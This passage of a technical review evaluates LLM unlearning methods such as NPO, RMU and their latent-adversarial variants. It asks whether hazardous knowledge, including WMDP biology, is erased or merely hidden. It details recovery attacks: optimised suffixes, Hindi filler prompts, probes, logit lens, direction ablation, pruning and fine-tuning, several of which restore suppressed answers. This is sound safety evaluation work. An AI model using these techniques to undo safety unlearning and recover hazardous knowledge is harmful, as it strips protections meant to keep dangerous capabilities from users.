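Adding the adversary to WHP-C cuts familiarity by about half under the jailbreak and by about two thirds in Spanish and with the summary. With the first lines in context, the difference is well within the margin of error. The drop with the summary is large partly because WHP-C does worse on that test than the original WHP method, which has no contrastive loss. Familiarity on that test is 0.071 with WHP and 0.039 with WHP-C plus the adversary.

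Plain unlearning (WHP-C) removed most of the original model's familiarity. It removed 80% on the summary test and 92% on ordinary prompts, compared with 93% and 95% for the latent-adversarial version (WHP-C-LAT).

Adding the adversary lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points, about two and a half standard errors, so the loss is probably real. A loss this small is unlikely to explain why familiarity with Harry Potter fell by half or more, although a generally weaker model would also show less familiarity.

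The benefit also depends on the set-up. When Sheshadri and colleagues used low-rank adapters and rescaled perturbations, the adversary lowered familiarity only from 0.130 to 0.119 with the summary and from 0.052 to 0.050 under the jailbreak. It also no longer reduced the MMLU score.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) studied other unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors, but its results suggest caution about tests of this kind. Plain questions in other languages recovered much less than adversarial prompts in English, which makes the Spanish test fairly mild. The automatic verdict on whether the attack had worked also agreed with a manual check in only seven of ten responses. If GPT-4 makes similar mistakes when it grades familiarity, they should affect both models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

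### Famous people on Llama-3

Yuan and colleagues used *RWKU*, a benchmark of questions about 200 famous people that Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built from Wikipedia with GPT-4. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama-3-8B could answer, so the model had something to forget. Some are fill-in-the-blank questions, some are direct questions, and others use tricks such as role play. A second set covers neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. For example, a model that has to forget J.K. Rowling should no longer be able to answer who wrote Harry Potter, but should still be able to answer who Harry's best friends are.

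The score is ROUGE-L recall. It takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the correct answer and the model's output, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Durham, Maine", then "Portland, Maine" scores 50%.

Yuan and colleagues chose ten people, trained a separate model to forget each one, and averaged the results. The retain loss in the table is the ordinary prediction loss on texts about unrelated people.

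| Model and method | Forget-set recall (%) | Neighbouring recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 46.3 | 76.5 |
| AdvNPO with retain loss | 21.4 | 70.5 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| NPO | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| AdvNPO | 18.7 | 58.6 |
| GA | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| AdvGA | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| GA with retain loss | 56.3 | 56.9 |
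| AdvGA with retain loss | 42.0 | 57.6 |

On Llama-3-8B, adding the adversary to NPO lowers forget-set recall by another 24.8 points, but it also lowers recall of neighbouring knowledge by 11.8 points. With the retain loss, the adversary lowers forget-set recall by nearly as much, and recall of neighbouring knowledge falls by only 6.0 points. AdvNPO therefore does more than damage the model at random, although it also suppresses some knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

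AdvGA on Llama-3.1-8B is much less selective. Compared with GA, it cuts forget-set recall by 42% and neighbouring recall by 41%, and the model's score on a general test of factual knowledge falls from 48.7 to 28.8. With the retain loss added, AdvGA still forgets more than GA and loses no neighbouring knowledge. The abstract gives the loss of neighbouring knowledge as less than 11.6%, but the individual comparisons range from a gain of 1.2% to a loss of 41%.

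On Llama-3-8B, AdvNPO's improvement over NPO is nearly the same on direct questions and the trick questions, at about 24 and 23 points. AdvGA's improvement over GA halves, from 16 points on direct questions to 8 on the trick questions.

When Yuan and colleagues unlearned news articles from Llama-2-7B, the benefit depended on the method. AdvGA scored 22.8 on reciting the articles word for word, against 73.5 for GA, which was worse than the original model's 58.4. AdvNPO gained less than it had on RWKU. When both methods used the same kind of retain loss, AdvNPO scored 45.6 on questions about the articles, against 52.1 for NPO. Without a retain loss, AdvNPO did not improve the recitation score (10.9, against 10.6 for NPO), but there was little left to improve, because NPO had already cut the model's score even on knowledge it should have kept, from 55.2 to 11.0. A later comparison in *Crossing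 the Margin Cliff* (2026) found no benefit, with NPO and a latent-adversarial version of NPO both scoring 0.313 on overall forgetting. A perturbation that was too weak or in the wrong layer could explain the tie, since the method is sensitive to both strength and layer.

RWKU also includes a test without questions, which measures the model's prediction loss on text about the forgotten person and on unrelated text. According to Jin and colleagues, a higher loss means that the model is less likely to have retained the text, so unlearning should raise the loss on the first kind of text but not on the second. Yuan and colleagues reverse this in their main text but give it correctly in their results table and appendix. Even with the correct reading, the Llama-3.1 results are hard to interpret. AdvNPO's loss on text about the forgotten people is 108.3, less than half the original model's 223.5,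 which would suggest that unlearning made the model retain the text better. The loss on unrelated text falls just as sharply. Something other than memory probably drives these scores, so they are poor evidence for either deletion or obfuscation.

### Attacks with an optimised suffix

An attacker can also run a computer search for a suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like nonsense but makes the forgotten answer more likely when added to the question. Yuan and colleagues optimised each suffix on several questions at once and first attacked ten Llama-3-8B models unlearned with plain NPO.

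Adversarial suffixes raised recall by up to 15.25 points. The abstract describes this as recovering the knowledge in 55.2% of questions, but that figure seems to be the highest recall under attack, and the models already scored about 40% without a suffix. Suffixes optimised on the original model worked almost as well as those optimised on the unlearned one, so an attacker wouldn't need the unlearned model's weights.

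Some suffixes came from questions about different people, so they can't contain the answers. Even these raised recall more than GPT-4's jailbreak-style rewordings of the questions did. Unless the suffixes only made the model's replies longer, which can also raise recall, the extra correct answers must have come from the model. This is good evidence that plain NPO had hidden at least some of the facts.

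For the comparison with AdvNPO, Yuan and colleagues helped the attacker more by optimising the suffixes on the test questions themselves. Recall rose by 15 points for NPO, which trains without the latent adversary, and by 8 points for AdvNPO. The difference is larger when measured as gap closed, the share of the lost score that an attack restores, because AdvNPO starts from a lower score. Based on scores on direct questions, the attack closes about 48% of the gap for NPO and about 14% for AdvNPO. Suffixes optimised on the original model worked well against NPO but had little effect on AdvNPO.

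The remaining rise is hard to interpret because a suffix optimised on the test questions can contain part of an answer. In one published example, a model trained with plain unlearning gives Stratford, Connecticut, as the place where Stephen King's family settled when he was eleven. With a suffix that ends in the letters "Dur", it gives the right answer, Durham, Maine. The same suffix also brings back the title of King's book *Different Seasons*, which the suffix doesn't visibly contain, so leaked answers can't easily explain every success. But AdvNPO's smaller rise could come from hidden knowledge, hints in the suffix, or both.

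### How much of the benefit comes from the search

Yuan and colleagues also varied where they added the perturbation and how long they optimised it, using one unlearned Llama-3-8B model. Shallow layers worked best, and the embedding layer didn't help. They suggest that early perturbations have more influence on the output and are therefore easier to optimise. They say the embedding layer failed because a perturbation there changes the whole prompt, while a real attacker only adds a suffix. This explanation is incomplete, because their formula doesn't confine a perturbation at layer 4 to a suffix either.

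Even the unoptimised random perturbation described earlier improved on plain NPO, and such a vector is very unlikely to point towards a particular answer. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the part of a random vector of length one that lies along any fixed direction has an average size of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random push puts only about 1.2% of its length into any given direction. If some direction would restore a forgotten answer, a random push is also as likely to move away from that answer as towards it. Random noise therefore can't help mainly by exposing hidden facts so that training can remove them. This favours the explanation suggested earlier, that noise makes forgetting less dependent on exact activations, which would also help the forgetting carry over to questions worded differently from the training text.

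The first few search steps added something, but how much is uncertain because the experiment covers a single model. Yuan and colleagues ran the suffix attack only on models trained with the full search, so noise alone might provide much of the same protection. Running the same attack on NPO with random noise and on AdvNPO would help determine whether it does.

### Why both explanations fit

If latent-adversarial training deletes the knowledge, translations, jailbreaks and suffixes should all fail because there is nothing left to recover. They should also fail if training leaves the knowledge in place but puts a strong block at a point that all these prompts have to pass through. The toy model with the raised threshold is an example of the second case, since the push it was trained against fails even though its stored answer is intact.

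Damage to neighbouring knowledge doesn't show whether unlearning deleted the target knowledge or hid it. Deleting facts about J.K. Rowling could damage facts about Harry Potter that depend on the same weights. But a block that responds to anything resembling Rowling would cause the same wrong answers while leaving both sets of facts in place.

It is also unclear what score complete deletion would produce. AdvNPO's 15.5% recall on Llama-3-8B is well above zero, but a model that had never read about these people would still guess some words correctly. RWKU has no known chance level, unlike WMDP, where it is 25%. Finding one would require retraining Llama-3 without text about people such as Stephen King, which would be expensive.

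These experiments support the claim that latent-adversarial training can suppress knowledge more strongly and over a wider range of prompts than plain unlearning, though it usually damages some related knowledge. Only a successful recovery could rule out deletion, and the suffixes optimised on other people provided that kind of evidence against deletion by plain NPO. Yuan and colleagues did not report the same test on AdvNPO. A clear rise in recall on that test would have been much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than the rise they measured.

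## Reading hidden activations with linear probes and the logit lens

A model that has lost a fact can give the same answers as one that blocks it and still differ internally. If the model works out the right answer in its middle layers and suppresses it later, researchers should be able to read the answer from the residual stream. They mainly use linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations, and the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to activations from before the last layer.

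The idea that targeted information often stays latent in a model after unlearning is older than latent-adversarial unlearning. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) cites Patil, Hase and Bansal's *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (2023) as evidence for it. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* that models often keep traces of content they have supposedly unlearned.

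### How a linear probe works

*LUMOS* (2026) gives a complete recipe. The experimenters write out each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, and run both texts through the model without changing its weights. After every layer, they record the activation vector $h$ at the last token, where the model has seen the whole question and answer. For each layer they then train a logistic regression,

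$$P(\text{correct}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

in which only $w$ and $b$ are learned. They choose the layer on a development set and report the probe's scores on separate test questions. The measure for choosing the layer is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. An uninformative probe has an AUROC of 0.5. For questions like those in WMDP, a probe can instead have four outputs, one for each letter, and chance is 25%.

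A linear probe must be tested on questions it wasn't trained on. Zephyr-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and WMDP has only 1,273 biology questions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels, including random ones.

Choosing the layer by its score on the test questions would also inflate the result. Suppose experimenters train on 80% of the biology questions and test on the other 255. A probe that has learned nothing will usually score within about 5 points of the 25% expected from guessing, but the best score among 32 such probes would average about 31% if their errors were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller.

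A probe that beats chance on new questions still doesn't prove that the answers are stored in the model. If question writers tend to make the right option the most detailed, a probe can learn to pick the most detailed option from the activations of any model trained on English. *LUMOS* takes its wrong answers from the model's own output where possible, so its probe might partly learn to recognise the model's phrasing.

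One safeguard is a control task, in which the same probe learns arbitrary labels attached to features of the input, such as a random label for each word. Its accuracy on that task shows how much the probe can learn by itself. For unlearning, a better comparison is the same probe trained on a model that never learned the facts, because its accuracy also reflects whatever the probe can infer from the wording alone.

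### The logit lens and its correction

The logit lens needs no training. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $F_k(h_k)$ the update that layer $k$ adds. The model's output logits are

$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell+\sum_{k\ge\ell}F_k(h_k)\Big]W_U,$$

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The logit lens leaves out all the later updates:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

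On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter applies this formula at the last token of the prompt, compares the logits for A, B, C and D, and takes the option with the highest logit as that layer's answer. Łucki and colleagues did this at three points in each layer: the output of the attention module, the residual stream after that output is added, and the output of the MLP, the layer's other main component.

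The logit lens applies the output matrix to intermediate vectors that often aren't ready for it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens gives no sensible prediction before layer 21. In more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had last read.

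The lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the averaged final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The final outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

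This bias could make a multiple-choice score look like chance. Suppose the lens adds 3 to the logit for "A" on every question, while the activations add 1 to the logit for the right letter. "A" then always has the highest logit, and the score is about 25%, even though the activations always encode the right answer. Subtracting each letter's average logit would raise the score to 100%.

Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, first passes the activation through a learned linear map and shift:

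$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

The tuned lens's parameters, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, are trained to reproduce the model's own final predictions, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" notes, citing Hewitt and Liang, that probes trained on true answers do have this problem. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

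A lens trained on an unlearned model learns to match final predictions that unlearning has changed. If its training text includes hazardous topics, the lens may learn to turn surviving traces of an answer into the same gibberish the model produces. Training the lens on the original model would avoid this. A lens that Belrose and colleagues trained on LLaMA-13B worked well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with an error at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. But RMU is designed to distort activations, so a lens trained on the original model may not work as well on an RMU model.

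The correction doesn't always help. *TULIP* (2026), an unlearning method that chooses layers separately for each input, needs to find a boundary in the network past which the target answer's logit should be higher. The plain logit lens found it more accurately than either the tuned lens or a newer alternative called the J-lens.

### Eight unlearning methods under rewording

Jang and colleagues used prompts, logits and probes to test eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions. They used Zephyr, Mistral and Llama-3 models but didn't test every method on every model. For some prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote the questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms or replaced those terms with variables. Other prompts put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before the question, or gave five worked examples first.

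Jang and colleagues scored each model on the text it produced and on its logits for the four answer letters, the usual WMDP measure. Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU gave a bare letter on only 37% of questions. It got 39% of those roughly 470 questions right, well above the 25% expected by chance. Jang and colleagues take this as some support for the view that unlearning mainly suppresses output. But on the remaining questions the logits scored only 25%, so they held no usable answers that were missing from the text. RMU may have had less effect on some questions than on others. Across methods, text and logit scores agreed closely.

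The clearest recovery came from ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another plain unlearning method. Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% after ELM. Adding Hindi filler before the question raised the score to 57.3%, closing about three quarters of the gap, while English and Latin filler raised it only to about 40%. The Hindi filler is placeholder text about fonts and page layout, so it can't have supplied any biology. ELM had therefore hidden at least part of the knowledge. It isn't clear why Hindi works so well, but Jang and colleagues suggest that how the model splits the text into tokens may disrupt the learned suppression.

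Five worked examples recovered little. The table gives logit scores for models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the best result from ten rewordings. TinyMMLU is a 100-question version of MMLU.

| Method | Original question (%) | Best rewording (%) | TinyMMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| PullBack & proJect | 32.3 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| Representation Rerouting | 32.4 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
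| RMU | 27.3 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.0 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 27.1 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| GradDiff (GA with a retain loss) | 27.4 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| Representation Noising | 25.3 | 26.8 | 37.2 |

RMU-LAT, the only latent-adversarial method in the comparison, resisted every rewording. Plain RMU did too, so this test shows no benefit from adding the adversary. Jang and colleagues class RMU among the methods that preserve general ability and RMU-LAT among those that reduce it somewhat, and they suggest that this loss may explain part of the robustness. A model too damaged to follow a reworded question will fail it even if it retains the biology knowledge.

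However, the evidence that the adversary causes extra damage is weak. RMU-LAT scored 3.2 points below RMU on tinyMMLU, but the test has only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a 1.2% loss on the full MMLU test when they added the adversary to RMU on Zephyr-7B, which seems too small to explain much of the resistance.

Jang and colleagues trained probes at different layers of Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning. After RMU, the probes recovered nothing useful, consistent with the WMDP paper. After ELM, the Hindi filler made the answers appear in the output and also let the probes recover them. Their appendix gives RMU-LAT's score on each rewording but no probe results for RMU-LAT.

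The ELM result is also a reason for caution about the RMU result. Filler in the prompt brought back answers that the ELM model had obscured, with no change to the weights. Someone who had probed that model only on the original questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The RMU model may likewise hold knowledge that none of these prompts activates.

### When a readout finds nothing

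Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) infer in *FALCON* that their unlearning is robust and has fundamentally altered the model's internal representations. FALCON is a plain unlearning method that changes only the layer where activations for the forget and retain sets overlap least. Training pushes forget-set activations away from those of the original model. On Yi-6B-Chat, a small open chat model, the biology score fell from 65.4% to 27.7%, and logit-lens readings from the attention and MLP components stayed close to the lower score. Prompts optimised for up to 2,000 steps raised the biology score to no more than 28.9%.

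The loss trains the model to alter its representations, so the flat readings confirm that training worked as designed, but they don't show what the weights still hold. FALCON leaves all other layers unchanged, and neither recovery test edits the model's activations or weights. Such an edit can recover answers that the logit lens misses. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, RMU scores 28.6% on the cyber questions both at the output and through the logit lens, but removing a direction from the model recovers most of the lost score.

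A readout can miss knowledge in several ways, for example when the information is encoded nonlinearly. If the answer depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, a linear probe can do no better than guess, while a small neural network could recover the answer perfectly.

Noise can also hide the information. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as adding persistent noise to the residual stream once the model detects a hazardous concept. Suppose a coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the answer, and the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A probe on that coordinate would be right only about 54% of the time, even though anyone who could remove the noise could read the answer. A constant shift would affect a probe less, because the probe can learn to subtract it during training. It could still obscure the answer in the logit lens, which makes no such correction.

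The logit lens has a blind spot of its own. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* considers a direction in the final hidden state that the output matrix maps to nearly the same change in every token's logit. Adding the same amount to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a fact stored along that direction has almost no effect on the output. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token. If the fact affects the hidden state only along this direction, and the remaining variation is independent of it, then

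$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The left side is the information the next token gives about the fact. On the right, $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally the direction changes the logits, and $\mu_S$ is the average position along that direction for each value of the fact. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the next token stops giving any information about the fact, but the hidden state can still hold as much as before. The theorem shows that such a model is possible, not that unlearning produces one. Since the logit lens uses the same output matrix, it would miss a fact hidden this way in the last layer, but a trained probe could find it.

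A linear probe can score below chance even when the model still holds the information being tested. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to recognise memorised passages, then altered the models along the direction the probe uses. The probe's accuracy fell below chance, but memorised and unmemorised passages remained separable. Reversing the answers of a yes-or-no probe that is right 10% of the time makes it right 90% of the time. Rupa and Andy warn that an audit quoting only the raw accuracy would wrongly report erasure. Reporting AUROC and training a fresh probe after unlearning would catch this case.

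Readings on facts the model should keep help distinguish selective forgetting from general damage. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compares unlearning at different layers using the probability that the logit lens assigns to correct answers. After unlearning at layer 2, recall on the Hindi retain set fell from 30.1% to 3.5%. Because that model also lost facts it should have kept, a low score on the forget set would be weak evidence of selective forgetting. After unlearning at layer 30, English recall on the forget set barely changed, from 29.39% to 29.42%, so the knowledge was still readable in that model.

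### When a readout finds the answer

A successful readout is more informative than a failed one, provided the probe didn't learn the answer during its own training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* used much more powerful probes than the linear classifiers above. For each layer, the experimenters copied the unlearned model's output matrix and trained the copy to generate forget-set answers from the activations. They trained on 80% of the question-and-answer pairs and tested on the rest. When asked the year of a party described in the news articles, one model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005.

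The paper reports similar leakage across several plain unlearning methods and three benchmarks. On WMDP biology questions with Zephyr-7B, RMU had a lower multiple-choice score than NPO (31.2% versus 42.5%), but the generative probe recovered more knowledge from RMU's activations. The paper concludes that linear probes can miss remaining knowledge, because a method can disturb how the model ranks the four answer letters without destroying the content of the answer.

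That may be right, but these probes have the capacity to learn a lot in training. For Zephyr-7B, the output matrix has about 131 million entries, and the probe trains on roughly 1,000 hazardous questions with their answers. It can learn which terms are common in such answers and how they go together. It might then produce a partly correct answer to a new question, and this would earn some credit because another language model grades the answers for leakage on a scale of 1 to 4. The paper mainly compares each probe with the model's own output. Comparing it with the same probe on a model that had never learned the facts would show how much of the probe's score came from its training.

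*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) used linear probes to test image classifiers after unlearning. Four unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten images to practically zero, but the probes still identified the class 70% to 83% of the time. A probe might classify cats quite well even from the activations of a network that had never seen a cat, because the network would have learned about fur and ears from other animals. The study therefore also probed a network retrained without the forgotten data. Probe accuracy after another method, SCRUB, was close to that of the retrained network.

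*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains its probe without using the deleted material. Its models learn artificial sequences built from rules, and fine-tuning then removes some of the rules. The experimenters train a linear probe to identify a hidden symbol using only sequences built from the kept rules, then test it on sequences in which a deleted rule produces the same symbol. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rule in the same way as the kept ones. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might still represent the deleted rule in a different way.

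Activation readouts can also predict how a model will behave under attack. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated how much knowledge remained in the activations of unlearned models with up to seven billion parameters, and the estimates correlated strongly with the success of adversarial attacks. This makes it less likely that readouts merely reflect what a probe has learned, but a correlation across many models can't rule that out for any one model.

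*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with known training histories, though it studied refusal training, not unlearning. One model received only safety training, and another was trained on 1,000 harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. Both refused almost all harmful requests, but a version of the J-lens found a slightly larger number of hazardous concepts in the second model. That model also became harmful sooner when the researchers repeated the harmful training. The largest average difference was about 0.1 extra hazardous concepts among the lens's top 20 words. Activations can therefore reveal a difference that doesn't show up in outputs, although this one was small and took several training runs to measure.

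### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published probe or logit-lens measurements of GA-LAT, RMU-LAT, AdvGA or AdvNPO, which would be the most direct test of whether their activations still contain the answers. The readouts described above come from plain unlearning or from models that weren't trained to unlearn in this way.

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who developed AGTAO and compared its adversary's latent perturbations with vectors for names from the forget and retain sets. The perturbations had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the forgotten names and close to zero with the retained ones. Two random vectors would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. Li and colleagues take the high similarity with forgotten names as a sign that training targets the right knowledge, but it also fits the earlier worry that the perturbation supplies part of the answer.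 Probing the finished model without the perturbation would help distinguish these explanations.

RMU-LAT would be a poor first method to test with probes. Its loss pushes forget-set activations at one layer towards a fixed point, so a probe at that layer or above would probably fail whether or not the knowledge was gone. Below the layers that RMU-LAT trains, the weights are unchanged, so a probe would give the same result as on the original model.

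GA-LAT and AdvNPO are better candidates because their losses act on the output, so the middle layers can still hold the answer. A raised threshold like the one in the toy model would be easy to detect, since the stored coordinate would still reveal the answer. Researchers could train probes on retained biology facts and test them on forgotten ones, in the original model and in versions unlearned with and without the adversary. If the probes still worked after latent-adversarial training, that would be strong evidence of obfuscation. If they worked after plain unlearning and failed only with the adversary, the knowledge might be gone, or the model might now store it in a form that the probes couldn't read.

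## Recovering knowledge by tampering with activations and weights

Probes and the logit lens read a model's activations without changing the model. In a tampering test, an experimenter changes the activations or the weights and then asks the model the same questions again. If the model now answers correctly, it must have kept the knowledge, unless the change itself supplied it. Interpreting these tests therefore requires working out what knowledge a given change could have added.

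### What an edit can add

In the toy model described earlier, doubling the stored coordinate brings out a hidden answer even if the person who doubles it doesn't know which answer is right. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark. If a model knew nothing relevant to the WMDP biology questions, an edit could raise its score above chance only by bringing in information about the answers. If the right letters are random, answering a fraction $p$ of four-option questions correctly takes at least

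$$2-H(p)-(1-p)\log_2 3$$

bits per question, where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. At 65%, this comes to about 0.51 bits per question, or 650 bits for all 1,273 questions.

About 40 numbers stored at 16 bits each could hold the answers, and most tampering tests change thousands or millions of numbers. An edit that looks small can therefore be large enough to carry the answers, as the soft tokens that reproduced random strings showed. How the experimenters chose the edit matters more than its size. If they used neither the test answers nor any text that contains them, the edit itself cannot supply hundreds of correct answers, however many numbers it changes.

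### Plain unlearning and refusal training on Zephyr-7B

Łucki and colleagues applied this kind of test to models unlearned with RMU and NPO, and to a model trained to refuse. They used the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained the other two themselves. An OpenAI model wrote multiple-choice questions from the forget-set papers. NPO training made the right answers to these questions less likely, with a retain loss to protect general ability. The refusal model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer a refusal to the right answer. It serves as a comparison because refusal training isn't meant to delete knowledge. If unlearning removes more knowledge than refusal training does, knowledge should be harder to recover from the RMU and NPO models than from the DPO model.

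The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original Zephyr-7B scores 64.4%.

| Test | What it changes | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | Nothing | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Direction ablation | Activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning | Sets 0.9% to 2.4% of weights to zero | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
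| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | Weights | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Optimised prefix | Prompt only | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The paper's text gives DPO's logit-lens score as 56%, but its results table gives 48.2%. With either figure, the answers were easiest to read from the refusal model and hardest from RMU. Direction ablation reversed this order, recovering all of the score RMU had lost but only part of what the other two had lost.

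### Removing one direction per layer

Direction ablation starts from the idea that unlearning may push activations on hazardous questions in a consistent direction. Łucki and colleagues ran such questions through the original and unlearned models and took the difference between the two average activations at each layer. Let $\hat r_\ell$ be that difference at layer $\ell$, scaled to length one. While the unlearned model answers a question, the edit replaces each activation with

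$$h'_\ell=h_\ell-(h_\ell\cdot\hat r_\ell)\,\hat r_\ell .$$

This removes the part of the activation that lies along $\hat r_\ell$ and leaves the other 4,095 dimensions alone. The weights don't change.

With this edit, the RMU model scored slightly higher than the original model, and its MMLU score stayed at about 57%. The logit lens had found almost nothing in the same RMU model, so a model can retain all the knowledge this benchmark measures even when the lens detects almost none of it.

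Ablating directions at different layers helps locate what survived. The published RMU model differs from the original only in layers 5, 6 and 7, and ablating the directions in those three layers was enough for full recovery. Ablation at layer 7 alone, where RMU's loss pulls forget-set activations towards a single point, raised the score to 56.7%. The content of the questions must have passed through layer 7 along with the shift that RMU added, because removing one direction couldn't have made the questions distinguishable again if every activation had reached that point. The upper layers, whose weights RMU doesn't change, could still answer the questions once the shift was removed.

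Łucki and colleagues found further signs that RMU works like a switch. They changed the spelling of words in the questions where the activations pointed most strongly along RMU's direction. On the altered questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model. Inserting characters at regular intervals, without looking at the activations, made no significant difference. The spelling changes added no biological information to the questions and left the model's weights unchanged.

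For NPO and DPO, by contrast, ablating a single layer raised scores to at most about 38%, and raising them further required edits at every layer. These methods seem to spread suppression through the network, which makes sense because their losses act on the final output and can change any layer.

### Whether the original model could supply the answers

One objection to using direction ablation as evidence is that the edit might put some of the hazardous facts back, because the direction comes partly from the original model, which contains them. One direction in each of Zephyr's 32 layers makes about 131,000 numbers, which is more than enough room for the answers, since they need only 650 bits.

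The way Łucki and colleagues computed the directions makes this unlikely. Averaging over many questions mostly cancels whatever is specific to any one of them, and they didn't optimise the directions to raise the test score. The edit is also the same for every question, so it can't make the model choose B on one question and D on the next unless the model's own processing already distinguishes them.

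Łucki and colleagues also computed directions without the original model. They compared the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text from either Wikipedia or MMLU.

| Source of the comparison activations | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, hazardous questions | 64.9 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| Unlearned model, Wikipedia text | 52.5 | 49.4 | 47.8 |
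| Unlearned model, MMLU questions | 54.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 |

The scores in the first row come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from the main results for RMU and NPO. For DPO the difference is more than 5 points, so the exact size of its recovery is uncertain.

Ablation closed 66% to 72% of RMU's gap without any help from the original model, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the unlearned model. The remaining 10 points or so could in principle have come from the original model, but a simpler explanation is that a direction separating hazardous biology from Wikipedia includes some of what marks a text as biology, and removing that could make the questions harder. The RMU model's MMLU score was also lower with these directions, at 52% to 54% instead of 57%, which suggests that ablating them removes something useful.

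NPO's results are even harder to reconcile with the objection. Its best recovery used the Wikipedia comparison, which involved no activations from the original model. If the original model had been supplying the answers, directions computed with its activations should have worked best.

### Pruning and ten harmless samples

Łucki and colleagues scored each weight by how much it mattered for the forget set and for MMLU, then pruned the weights that mattered only for the forget set by setting them to zero. This restored hazardous knowledge in the unlearned models, although in an ordinary model it might be expected to destroy it. Presumably, the weights that matter most on hazardous text in an unlearned model are the ones that suppress the knowledge. Pruning 0.9% of weights raised RMU's score by 24 points, pruning 2.4% raised the refusal model's by 22.5 points, and pruning 2.0% raised NPO's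 by about 11 points.

Pruning uses some outside information, because the choice of which weights to delete depends on hazardous text. But deleting weights is a poor way to add new facts to a model, particularly when nobody chose the deletions to improve test answers. The rise in test performance is therefore good evidence that at least some of the knowledge had stayed in the remaining weights.

Fine-tuning is the least restricted edit because it can move weights in any direction that lowers the loss. The low-rank adapters that Łucki and colleagues trained had hundreds of millions of trainable parameters, so the evidence that fine-tuning recovered knowledge rather than taught it depends entirely on what the training text contained. The retain-set samples came from harmless biology papers. For NPO and DPO, the researchers first turned that material into multiple-choice questions.

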